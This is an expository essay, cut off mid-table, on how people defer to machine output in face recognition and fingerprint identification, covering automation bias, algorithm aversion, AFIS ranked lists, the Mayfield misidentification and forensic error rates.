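People who are unsure often pause, stumble over words or rephrase what they have said, and listeners use these signs to decide how much to believe. Kidd and Birhane argued in 2023 that AI systems give answers without such signs, so people may assume the answers are more certain than they are. Face recognition software, for example, can present a candidate in the same layout whether the probe is a passport portrait or a blurred still. A weak match score indicates uncertainty, but only someone who knows how to read the scale will notice it.

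In the 2026 experiment by Pearson and colleagues, people followed AI guidance about as often as human guidance. This result does not settle whether machines are persuasive because they show no hesitation. All the guidance came on standardised cards, so the supposed human advisers never paused or corrected themselves, and they showed no more doubt than the AI. If missing hesitation is what makes machines persuasive, removing it from human advice should make the two about equally persuasive, but the result would be the same if hesitation made no difference. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a human adviser who sounds unsure on some trials and not on others.

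This explanation also applies to reports written by people. A signed laboratory report contains no pauses either, so an officer who reads it may overestimate the examiner's certainty.

People's doubts may be too vague to outweigh a steady answer. Pearson and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5, and higher confidence went with higher accuracy. They also calculated meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It was 0.09 in the human-guidance group and 0.13 in the AI group. Meta-d′ is on the same scale as d′, which was about 0.9, and the two would be roughly equal if confidence drew on all the evidence behind the decisions. On these figures, participants had only a faint idea of which faces they had got wrong, and so of when they most needed advice.

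### The precision of a number

In conversation, people who are guessing tend to give round numbers, so a figure like 42.8 suggests a measurement. Face search software produces such figures for every candidate. The decimals show how finely the software calculates similarity, and they appear even when the match is worthless. An investigator could easily mistake them for a sign of accuracy.

It is plausible that numbers make a machine's output seem more certain, but there is little direct evidence for this. People can defer to machines that give no numbers, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did, and numbers do not reliably make people defer. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley investigated the tendency to disregard imperfect aids even when their advice might help, using an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. In other experiments,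 experts gave a machine's stated probabilities too little weight.

A number could even reduce undue deference, because people can use it to tell a strong result from a weak one, which they cannot do with a bare verdict. Students in Skitka's scenarios used percentages sensibly, but those percentages described how often a source was right, which a raw match score does not. Researchers could test the effect of precision directly by showing people the same candidates with a score of "98.2", a score of "about 98" or the words "strong match", and checking whether the decimals alone made them more willing to accept a false candidate.

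### Saved attention and effort

In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, entered part of the code for a navigation beacon. The flight computer listed the nearby beacons that matched, and the crew selected the first out of habit. That beacon was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon crashed into a mountain. Dzindolet and colleagues opened their report with this accident. The crew's choice resembles that of an examiner, who also has a ranked list of similar candidates and a strong habit of starting at the top.

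One explanation is that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut and stop checking it, because checking takes time and attention and the answer is usually right. The shortcut can also narrow the options they consider. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had not seen the plan.

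The best evidence for the shortcut is the contrast between Skitka's flight simulation and her written scenarios, where students did not have to look for the contrary evidence themselves. In her second flight experiment, she told some students to verify every direction, and half saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each one. Neither measure gave busy students more attention for checking, and neither significantly reduced their errors. Explaining automation bias to students did reduce the number of wrong directions they followed.

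If the aid saved attention, students should have had more of it for their other task, keeping a marker on a moving target. But they did this no better with the aid than without it, and they rated the session just as difficult and said they had tried just as hard. They may have left the spare attention unused, or they may have followed the aid for reasons that had little to do with saving effort.

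Each soldier photograph had disappeared by the time students answered, so they could no longer check it, yet the detector still seems to have influenced them. In such cases, the machine's output may affect how people interpret what they have already seen. More time for checking would not necessarily remove that influence.

### Shared responsibility

People sometimes work less carefully in groups because they feel less personally responsible for the result. Skitka cited a vigilance experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as they did alone. Working with a machine might have the same effect. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that a decision aid can even become a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their decisions.

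In the first flight experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directions. The correlation was 0.66, the strongest in Skitka's table. But students answered the question after flying, and someone who had just followed the aid for an hour might agree that it had relieved them of some responsibility, whatever their original reason for following it.

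Skitka's second experiment tested shared responsibility more directly by adding another person. In 48 of the crews, a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. These crews should have been less vigilant than students flying alone if responsibility shrinks as more parties share it, but should have made fewer errors if a second observer helps catch them. Skitka found no significant difference between the two groups. The two effects may have cancelled out, but the result does not support a simple version of either idea.

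Another approach is to increase people's sense of responsibility and see whether they defer less, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The researchers attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, and commission errors partly to a failure to take other information into account and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. Skitka's scenario studies had seemed to rule out this belief as a cause.

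The result with professionals was less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also linked the benefit to seeing oneself as accountable. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. The link Mosier and colleagues found with felt accountability is also only a post hoc correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to check and to say they feel accountable.

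Even the positive result with students does not show that people defer because they feel less responsible. Accountable people may just try harder, and so make fewer of the errors that come from saving effort. Accountability could therefore help even if a lack of it did not cause the problem.

### When people avoid algorithms instead

High expectations of machines can also lead people to distrust them. If people think a machine should almost never be wrong, a single error may convince them that it is broken, whereas they would forgive a person for the same mistake. Dzindolet and co-workers found something like this in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). Students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err.

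In earlier experiments with the soldier photographs, students gave their own answer before they saw the detector's. At the end they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether the payment would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent chose their own answers. In a related experiment, 67 percent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

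Dzindolet and colleagues believed that the results differed from those of their other experiment because people rely too much on an answer they see first and too little on one they see after making up their minds. That may be right, but the two experiments also measured different things. One measured how far the detector influenced each answer, while in the other, students chose once between two judges. A person could let a machine influence many small decisions and still refuse to let it do the whole job.

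The usual name for this refusal, "algorithm aversion", comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore then reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a person.

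The findings conflict partly because Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm after watching it fail, while Logg's took advice without first seeing how the adviser had performed. But visible errors don't always reduce reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues described experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, choosing between manual and automatic control of each subsystem. People rarely changed their choice during a session, even though one subsystem failed periodically.

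Expertise, or at least people's confidence in their own ability, also affects how much they rely on an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Lay people's preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. In one of the soldier experiments, 23 percent of students explained their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves. A study may therefore find appreciation when it compares machine advice with another person's advice, but aversion when it compares machine advice with the participant's own judgement.

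The kind of task probably matters as well. People seem readier to accept an algorithm's answer when the task looks like measurement than when it looks like a matter of taste, though Logg and colleagues also found that people favoured algorithmic advice when forecasting romantic attraction. A task's difficulty may better predict how much people rely on an algorithm. Pearson and colleagues cited a 2021 study by Bogert, Schecter and Watson, which found that people come to rely more on algorithms than on other people's opinions as a task gets harder. They also cited evidence that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy.

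Several features of police searches should favour deference to the software. Comparing two faces or prints looks like an objective task, it is often hard, and the people who do it may never learn which of the software's candidates were wrong. But fingerprint examiners are experts who have reason to trust their own judgement, which should make them less likely to defer.

The results from 2026 suggest that these conditions do not yet predict people's behaviour very well. Pearson and colleagues recruited ordinary internet users, chose faces that were difficult to judge but had a factual answer, and compared AI guidance with another person's guidance. This design should have favoured algorithm appreciation, and the researchers were surprised not to find it. The AI group agreed with its guidance on 1.5 more faces out of 80 than the human-guidance group did (95 percent confidence interval from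 about 0.4 fewer to 3.4 more). When the guidance was wrong, the AI group followed it on 17.9 faces out of 40 and the human-guidance group on 16.7. These results are consistent with a small preference for AI, but not a large one.

These results may not generalise far. The guidance was right only half the time, so some participants may have noticed that it was useless and stopped caring where it came from. Their pay also did not depend on their answers. Participants described their own reliance poorly. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces, against 43.5 for those who said they had not used it. Questionnaires about trust in machines may be a poor measure of how people use a machine's advice.

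### Separating the machine from its answer

Most of the evidence above cannot show that people treat machines differently from other sources, because participants may have anchored on whatever answer came first. A few studies besides Pearson and colleagues' have compared human and machine advisers. In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared reliance on automated and human aids in experiments with nearly 275 students, and Howard and colleagues have since compared human and computer sources in face matching. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants screening X-ray images received advice from both sources at once and made far too little use of either.

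Research on advice has a convenient measure for such comparisons, the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. In a hypothetical example, people first put the chance that two photographs show the same person at 40 percent, and then see a figure of 90 percent. Their weight of advice is 0 if they stay at 40 percent and 1 if they move to 90 percent.

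| Stated source of the 90 percent | Average final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| A number drawn at random | 45 percent | 0.1 |
| A human examiner | 55 percent | 0.3 |
| Face recognition software | 65 percent | 0.5 |

The random number has no value as evidence, so its weight of 0.1 comes from anchoring alone. People give advice a weight of 0.3 when it comes from a competent examiner and 0.5 when it comes from software. Only the difference between those two weights would show that the machine source matters. If they were equal, people would be deferring because they had seen an answer first, and replacing the computer with a colleague would not help.

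For the last step to count as bias, participants would also have to know that the examiner and the software were equally accurate. Otherwise they might reasonably give the software more weight because they believed it was right more often. The researchers would also have to match the wording and presentation, then vary hesitation and numerical precision separately to see whether either accounts for the difference.

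Such an experiment would need roughly 950 participants, about three times as many as Pearson and colleagues had, if it used their design and the true effect of an AI label were as small as the 1.5 faces in their results. That number would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

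## How ranked computer lists affect fingerprint examiners

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or internet users, but researchers have also tested working fingerprint examiners.

### From a suspect's prints to a list of look-alikes

Before automated searching, detectives usually had to supply a suspect, and the examiner compared the latent print with the prints of that person and perhaps a few others. With an AFIS, the examiner can start from the print alone and compare it with the prints of ten or twenty candidates who may have no connection to the crime.

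A close resemblance is weaker evidence when it comes from searching a large database than when it comes from comparing a few suspects. Suppose one finger in 100 million resembles a particular latent print closely enough to fool an examiner. If detectives bring in three innocent suspects, the chance that any of their 30 fingers is that similar is about 1 in 3.3 million. A database of 50 million people holds 500 million fingers, so it would contain about five look-alikes, and the software is designed to find them.

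In 2010 Itiel Dror and Jennifer Mnookin argued that examiners using an AFIS may need a stricter standard for how much similarity is enough. In a 2011 report funded by the US Justice Department, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim found no guidance on this from the profession's standards group, its main association or the dozens of laboratories they had looked at. Nor could examiners easily work out for themselves how much stricter to be. In *Latent Fingerprint Examination* (2017), Thompson, Black and colleagues concluded that ridge patterns vary greatly between people, but that research is not an adequate basis for judging how rare a given feature or set of features is.

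Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu (2021) measured how often close non-matches deceive examiners. Their abstract, which appears in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), describes a mandatory proficiency test that 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took. The test included two close non-matches. On one pair, 17 of 107 agencies (15.9 percent) wrongly declared a match, and on the other, 27 of 96 (28.1 percent) did. These rates are very high, but they come from only two pairs, one of which had already caused trouble in earlier studies. They indicate how examiners handle an especially deceptive candidate, but are little help in estimating how often a search produces one.

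### Altered lists in normal casework

Dror and Wertheim tested whether a candidate's position in the list, or the score next to it, changes how an examiner judges the candidate. They ran three experiments, each with new prints and about 55,200 comparisons. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), by Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, covers only the first experiment, which changed the candidates' positions but not their scores.

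The 23 examiners in that experiment were all qualified to testify in court, and 11 were professionally certified. They did not know they were in a study, because the lists arrived through the remote software they used for normal casework. The researchers searched 160 latent prints of medium or low quality against a NIST collection of prints from just over 3,000 people. Half the searches returned lists of 10 candidates and half returned lists of 20.

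The researchers then put the true match at the top of the list, near the top, low down or at the bottom, or left it out. Different examiners saw the same latent print with its true match in different positions. Each examiner worked through 160 lists, for a total of 3,680, of which 1,832 contained the true match. Examiners had to judge every candidate on a list as an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different finger) or inconclusive, even after they had made an identification.

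### What position did

Examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4 percent. These misses were either false exclusions, where the examiner ruled out the right finger, or false inconclusives, where the examiner couldn't decide. The table averages the results for short and long lists.

| Position of the true match | False inconclusives | False exclusions | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 12.1 percent | 14.1 percent | 26.2 percent |
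| 2nd of 10 or 3rd of 20 | 12.2 percent | 16.1 percent | 28.3 percent |
| 8th of 10 or 15th of 20 | 15.5 percent | 15.8 percent | 31.3 percent |
| Last | 11.2 percent | 15.1 percent | 26.3 percent |

Examiners missed the true match about as often when it was at the top of the list as when it was at the bottom, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The miss rate at the top differed from the rate at all lower positions combined by 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. The experiment therefore did not detect an effect of position, though a modest one is possible.

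Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was first in the list than when the same print appeared lower down. The times for last place are too high because they include the clicks needed to submit the list. Examiners also spent longer on each true match in a list of 10 than in a list of 20.

Examiners missed true matches more often in quick comparisons, especially when the match was lower in the list rather than at the top. The difference between positions faded in longer comparisons. If the researchers measured time in seconds and used natural logarithms, their fitted curves meet at a little over two minutes.

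The 2012 abstract states that position affected false exclusions and false inconclusives, which overstates the evidence, since position had no overall effect and only this interaction with time. Examiners also decided for themselves how long to spend on each comparison. They may look longer at a true match as they find more similarities, and quickly dismiss one that looks wrong, so quick comparisons would be associated with misses even if haste caused none of them. If longer comparisons did prevent misses, examiners should have missed clearly fewer of the true matches at the top of the list, since they spent the most time on those.

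Dror has argued that bias can alter how someone reaches a decision without altering the decision itself. An examiner who has already seen ample evidence of a match won't change the verdict because of a small bias in either direction. This argument is plausible and would explain why a candidate's position in the list affected the time examiners took but not their overall misses. However, it is hard to disprove because almost any null result would fit it.

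False identifications were much rarer, with 49 in 55,200 comparisons, or 0.09 percent. In 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match in the same list, which cannot be right, so the researchers treated these as possible clerical errors, such as double clicks. The errors clustered in the first two positions on the list, with or without those 37.

These errors may have clustered near the top because the candidates there looked more like the print being searched, rather than because of their position. The researchers moved the true match but seem to have left the software's wrong candidates in order of similarity. Dror and Wertheim replied that false identifications occurred near the top even in lists with the true match further down. If similarity were the cause, they argued, such errors would appear only in lists without the true match. But examiners missed over a quarter of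 true matches, and an examiner who missed the true match could still accept a look-alike. A better test would be to shuffle the wrong candidates and see whether the errors still clustered near the top.

### What the scores did

In the second experiment, the researchers raised the high scores and lowered the low scores on some lists. This had no significant effect on how often examiners missed the true match (p = 0.19). Examiners made 31 false identifications. Dror and Wertheim reported that the scores affected these in the longer lists, but the result was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

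Some lists in this experiment also had their images shuffled, so that neither position nor score reflected an image's real similarity to the latent. The odds of missing a true match were about 47 percent higher in shuffled lists. This is the most direct evidence in the report that a list can lead examiners to miss a match. Shuffling changed both position and score, roughly halving the average score next to the true match, so the result does not separate their effects. In the 10-candidate lists, shuffling was also associated with more false identifications, though there were only 16 to analyse.

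The third experiment varied positions and scores together. Shuffling no longer had a significant effect on misses (p = 0.57), and neither did the wider scores (p = 0.47) or the position of the true match (p = 0.88). This time, position did not significantly affect how long examiners looked, but they spent longer on true matches with higher scores. The researchers also fitted a more complicated model, keeping whichever terms improved the fit. It produced several interactions, and some of its main effects were the opposite of what they had predicted. Results selected in this way need to be confirmed on new data.

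Dror and Wertheim concluded that ranking affects examiners more than scores do. Their first experiment supports this for the time examiners spent looking, but the third showed the reverse. Across all three experiments, position and score sometimes changed how long examiners looked, but neither consistently affected whether they recognised the true match. The prints seem to have mattered more, since the miss rate was 27 percent with the first set, 25 percent with the second and 16 percent with the third.

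Examiners with limited time have good reason to concentrate on the top of the list, because most matches that an AFIS finds are in first place. Spending more time there is therefore not necessarily automation bias. The researchers made position uninformative, but the examiners had no way of knowing that. The study also had no comparison group that saw candidates without ranks or scores, so it cannot show whether the usual display makes examiners more or less accurate overall. For similar reasons, Dror and Wertheim thought it premature to recommend changes such as shuffling the list.

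Two other features of the study may have made the lists look safer than they are in practice. A collection of 3,000 people contains few close non-matches, whereas the databases police search hold many millions. The study also required examiners to compare every candidate. Some agencies let examiners stop after the first identification, so one who wrongly accepted the first candidate would never see the right one if it were eighth.

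### Misleading context and colleagues' verdicts

Other experiments have tested the effect of information from outside the list. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and David Charlton gave examiners pairs of prints they had judged before, this time with misleading information about the case. The examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements. Only a handful of examiners took part, so the percentage is very uncertain. People who judge a poor print twice also sometimes reach different conclusions, so the misleading information may not have caused every change.

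*Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) reports a larger experiment on how examiners check a colleague's work. In it, 43 specialists and 86 medical students received the same six comparisons. Sixteen of the specialists saw conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally known expert, 12 saw conclusions attributed to a competent examiner, and the other 15 saw only the prints. The students were divided the same way.

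Among participants who saw someone else's conclusions, specialists made 4 errors and students made 46. There were more students, but if the researchers divided them evenly, the students still made five to six times as many errors per comparison. The information did influence the specialists, but it made them more reluctant to declare a match.

These specialists were reacting to human opinions in an experiment, so the result may not apply to an AFIS. But it shows that experts can respond to a suggestion by becoming more cautious. Researchers who looked only for extra false identifications would miss this effect.

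### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. The FBI then identified the wrong man, as the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

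An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven minutiae on one of the prints and searched the bureau's AFIS, which held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The software returned 20 candidates from its criminal file. The fourth highest score belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and Green concluded that the print was his. A second examiner, John Massey, knew of Green's conclusion and confirmed it. Their unit chief, Michael Wieners, reviewed the comparison and agreed.

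On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and got a negative result. The laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" before it had found out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. According to a later report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised to him and his family.

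In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the investigators first blamed the unusual similarity of the two men's fingerprints. Up to ten minutiae in the two prints had roughly the same positions, directions and number of ridges between them. Moses said he had never seen or read of prints from different people that shared even eight.

The investigators also blamed circular reasoning. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed his reading of five of the seven minutiae he had marked for the search, so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. Daoud's prints later showed that four of those five original readings had been correct. Green also counted as matches five features that did not exist on Daoud's finger. The FBI examiners relied on tiny details such as pores, and explained away differences that should have ruled Mayfield out. Wieners found one pair of dots "very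 persuasive", but it was missing from another impression of the same finger made on the same day.

Some members of an international panel that reviewed the error for the FBI thought the examiners had too much faith in the AFIS. The Inspector General's office rejected this view because the software had suggested 20 people and ranked Mayfield fourth. Green had also searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. He passed over three candidates with higher scores than Mayfield, which is good evidence that he did not simply defer to the ranking.

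The search still contributed to the error. The investigators pointed out that an AFIS looks for the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. Ten shared minutiae would be strong evidence against someone whom detectives already suspected for other reasons, but they are weaker evidence against someone found by searching 47 million people for the closest prints. Ken Smith, a panel member, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated false identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had started with a computer search. He gave no figure for correct identifications from such searches, so his experience doesn't provide an error rate.

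Panel members also thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later checks. The Inspector General's office found too little evidence to conclude this. Massey declined an interview and left no notes, though colleagues said he was independent and had not rushed. The investigators gave weight to Moses's agreement because he was under no pressure from colleagues at the FBI. But Moses also knew the bureau's answer, and he later said his mind had shifted "toward agreement" with it. His mistake shows that the error could happen without office pressure, but it leaves open whether knowing the answer influenced him.

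Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. That could be because the first examiners were very careful or because verifiers nearly always agreed with them.

### How often examiners are wrong

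In 2006 an FBI committee recommended measuring examiners' accuracy in a black-box study, which records whether their conclusions are right and ignores how they reached them. The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the results in 2011, according to the National Institute of Justice's *History and legacy latent fingerprint black box study*. The 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons between prints from different people, and five examiners made all of those errors. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 percent of comparisons between prints from the same person, and 85 percent of examiners made at least one such error.

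The FBI has since replaced its AFIS with a larger system that is better at finding look-alikes, so the old rates might no longer hold. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 practising examiners on prints from searches of the new system. The latent prints came from 150 fingers of 23 people, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). Each examiner was assigned 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportions.

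| Examiner's response | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Exclusion | 4.2 percent | 69.8 percent |
| Inconclusive | 17.5 percent | 12.9 percent |
| Print of no value | 15.8 percent | 17.2 percent |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. They made up 0.2 percent of responses, or about 23 of 11,394, and a single examiner made most of them. Most examiners made none, so the risk to an innocent person depended heavily on who did the comparison.

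In the 2025 study, no two examiners made the same false identification, which suggests that an independent second look would catch many of these errors. But in the Mayfield case, four examiners made the same one. Mayfield's print may have been exceptionally deceptive, or the three examiners who came after Green may have agreed partly because they knew his conclusion. The 2025 study found too few errors to show how often independent examiners would repeat a mistake on a print like Mayfield's.

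The 0.2 percent is also a rate per comparison. If it applied equally to every candidate, an examiner who compared a latent print with 20 wrong candidates would have about a 4 percent chance of making at least one false identification. The real figure is probably lower for most examiners, because one examiner's many errors raised the average and because candidates further down the list tend to look less like the latent print.

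The risk is much greater for a close non-match. In the 2025 study, an identification was about 300 times as likely when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different people (62.6 / 0.2). Dividing the same 62.6 percent by the false positive rates that Koehler and Liu found for their two hard pairs gives likelihood ratios of only about 4 and 2. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes different examiners and tests, but it shows that an average error rate may be a poor measure of the risk for a particular candidate. The 2025 study gave examiners pairs of prints to judge, so it did not measure the effect of seeing a rank or a score.

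Examiners fail to find the right person far more often than they name the wrong one, often because the software doesn't list the right person. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science research centre at Iowa State University, reported on test prints that examiners had searched in an AFIS. The examiners made no false positives and missed the right candidate only twice when the software returned it. Yet they reported no match for 41 percent of the test prints even though the right person was in the database. Nearly all of those misses must have come from searches that left the right person off the list.

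## Whether stating an error rate changes decisions

Researchers can now estimate how often fingerprint examiners declare a false match, so examiners, jurors and investigators could take that rate into account. A common claim is that they ignore it, and are as sure of a match after hearing "wrong 1 time in 500" as they were before. Testing this claim requires knowing how much the rate should change their confidence, and in some cases it should barely change it.

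### The limit an error rate sets on a match

Suppose examiners wrongly declare a match in 1 of every 500 comparisons between different people's prints, which is about the rate Hicklin and colleagues found in 2025. The likelihood ratio for a reported match then can't exceed about 500, however rare the ridge pattern is. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken made this argument for DNA in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003).

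A laboratory can report a match with the wrong person for either of two reasons. The two people may really share a DNA profile, which happens with the random match probability (RMP). Or their profiles differ and the laboratory makes a mistake, which happens with the false positive probability (FPP). If the laboratory always reports a match when the suspect is the source, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

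1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)].

| Share of strangers with the same profile | Likelihood ratio if the laboratory never errs | Likelihood ratio if it errs 1 time in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 334 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | just under 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | just under 500 |

If a laboratory makes an error 1 time in 500, a match to a profile found in one person in a billion is hardly stronger evidence than a match to a profile found in one person in a million.

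Even 500 is too high a limit for fingerprints, because examiners also miss true matches and the error rate averages easy and hard prints. For close non-matches like the two in the Chinese proficiency test, the limit is below 10.

When Thompson, Taroni and Aitken wrote, courts in many jurisdictions refused to hear about a DNA match without a random match probability, but no court had rejected a match for lack of data on false positives. Some judges reasoned that jurors could use common sense to assess mislabelled samples and similar mistakes. But jurors who know that laboratories make mistakes still don't know whether they make them 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10,000, and even experts disagreed about the rate. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had read a mixture of the victim's DNA and the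 rapist's as one person's profile, and that profile happened to match Durham's. He left prison in 1997, after further tests excluded him.

How much a ratio of 500 achieves depends on the odds before the match.

| Odds that the suspect is the source, before the match | Odds after it | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 percent |
| 1 to 10 | 50 to 1 | 98 percent |
| 1 to 100 | 5 to 1 | 83 percent |
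| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 2 | 33 percent |

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken used prior odds of 2 to 1 for a case with fairly strong other evidence, and 1 to 1,000 for a suspect found through a database search with little other evidence against them. They based their standards for conviction on two old sayings. William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies odds of guilt of at least 10 to 1. Thomas Starkie's version had ninety-nine guilty people, which implies at least 99 to 1. A match with a likelihood ratio of 500 meets Blackstone's standard if the prior odds were at least 1 to 50, and Starkie's if they were at least about 1 to 5.

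People who hear that a laboratory falsely reports a match 1 percent of the time may assume that any match it reports is 99 percent likely to be true. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken called this the false positive fallacy. If the odds of a true match were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a reported match has only a 9 percent chance of being true. (The article prints 0.0999, but its formula gives 0.0909.) The fallacy is a case of base-rate neglect, judging from new evidence while ignoring how likely something was to begin with.

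A stated error rate should also raise some people's trust in a match and lower others', depending on what they believed before. Someone who thought examiners were infallible should trust a match less after hearing "1 in 500", while someone who had guessed 1 in 20 should trust it more. An experiment could therefore find no average change even if every participant used the figure sensibly.

### What examiners believe about their own errors

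For about a century, forensic scientists and courts treated fingerprint identification as infallible or nearly so, according to *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*. A 1985 FBI manual called it infallible. In January 2003, the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit said on *60 Minutes* that the probability of error was 0 percent. Sixteen months later, the FBI had to admit that it had wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to another man's print.

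*After Uniqueness* quotes a prominent fingerprint examiner who traced claims of a zero error rate to the premises that ridged skin is unique and permanent. Even if both premises are true, an examiner can still be wrong, because the examiner compares an impression, often a smudged one, rather than the skin itself. Some early advocates of DNA testing arrived at a zero error rate by counting only the test's own errors, not those of the people who ran it. The International Association for Identification, a professional body for examiners, advised its members in 2010 to stop claiming a zero rate, as Garrett and Mitchell noted in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013).

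Some analysts still believed that their error rates were close to zero. *Perceptions and Estimates of Error Rates in Forensic Science* (Murrie, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 183 practising analysts from a wide range of disciplines at the start of five training programmes. After hearing an explanation of false positives and false negatives, each analyst chose from 14 error rates for their own discipline, ranging from about 1 in 2 to "such an error is impossible".

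| Analysts' estimate for their discipline | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion or lower, including "impossible" | 38 percent | 22 percent |
| "Impossible" | 10 percent | 6 percent |

When asked where their estimate came from, 78.7 percent gave no source. A rate of 1 in 500 is two million times as high as 1 in a billion.

These figures cover many disciplines, so they may overstate fingerprint examiners' confidence. Analysts in forensic biology, the field that includes DNA, typically gave lower error estimates than those who compare patterns such as fingerprints. Laboratories often report random match probabilities of about one in a billion for a full DNA profile, and some biologists may have given that number when asked about errors. Analysts also said that they try harder to avoid false positives than false negatives. That preference is a good reason to expect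 fewer false positives, but it doesn't justify an estimate of one in a billion. Martire, Ballantyne and colleagues (2019), in *Forensic science evidence*, found that both practitioners and lay people appear to overestimate how reliable forensic evidence is.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether stated error rates make practising examiners more cautious, by giving them different rates and comparing their conclusions. It is also not obvious how a stated rate should change their decisions. A rate averaged over thousands of comparisons doesn't show which conclusions are wrong, so an examiner can only respond by requiring more evidence before every identification. That would prevent some false matches but also miss more true ones.

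### What mock jurors do with an admission of error

Much more evidence exists for mock jurors, who read a short account of a crime or trial and judge the defendant. Garrett and Mitchell recruited 1,252 people online, mostly from the United States and India, to read about a masked man who robbed a convenience store with a gun. The police arrested someone nearby, but he had none of the proceeds and the clerk couldn't identify him. One group read only this account. The other 15 groups also read a fingerprint examiner's testimony, in wordings based on professional guidelines and trial transcripts. Participants rated the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even chance. Those who had read testimony also estimated the probability that the defendant had left his prints at the scene.

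| Testimony | Guilt rating | Probability that he left his prints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | not asked |
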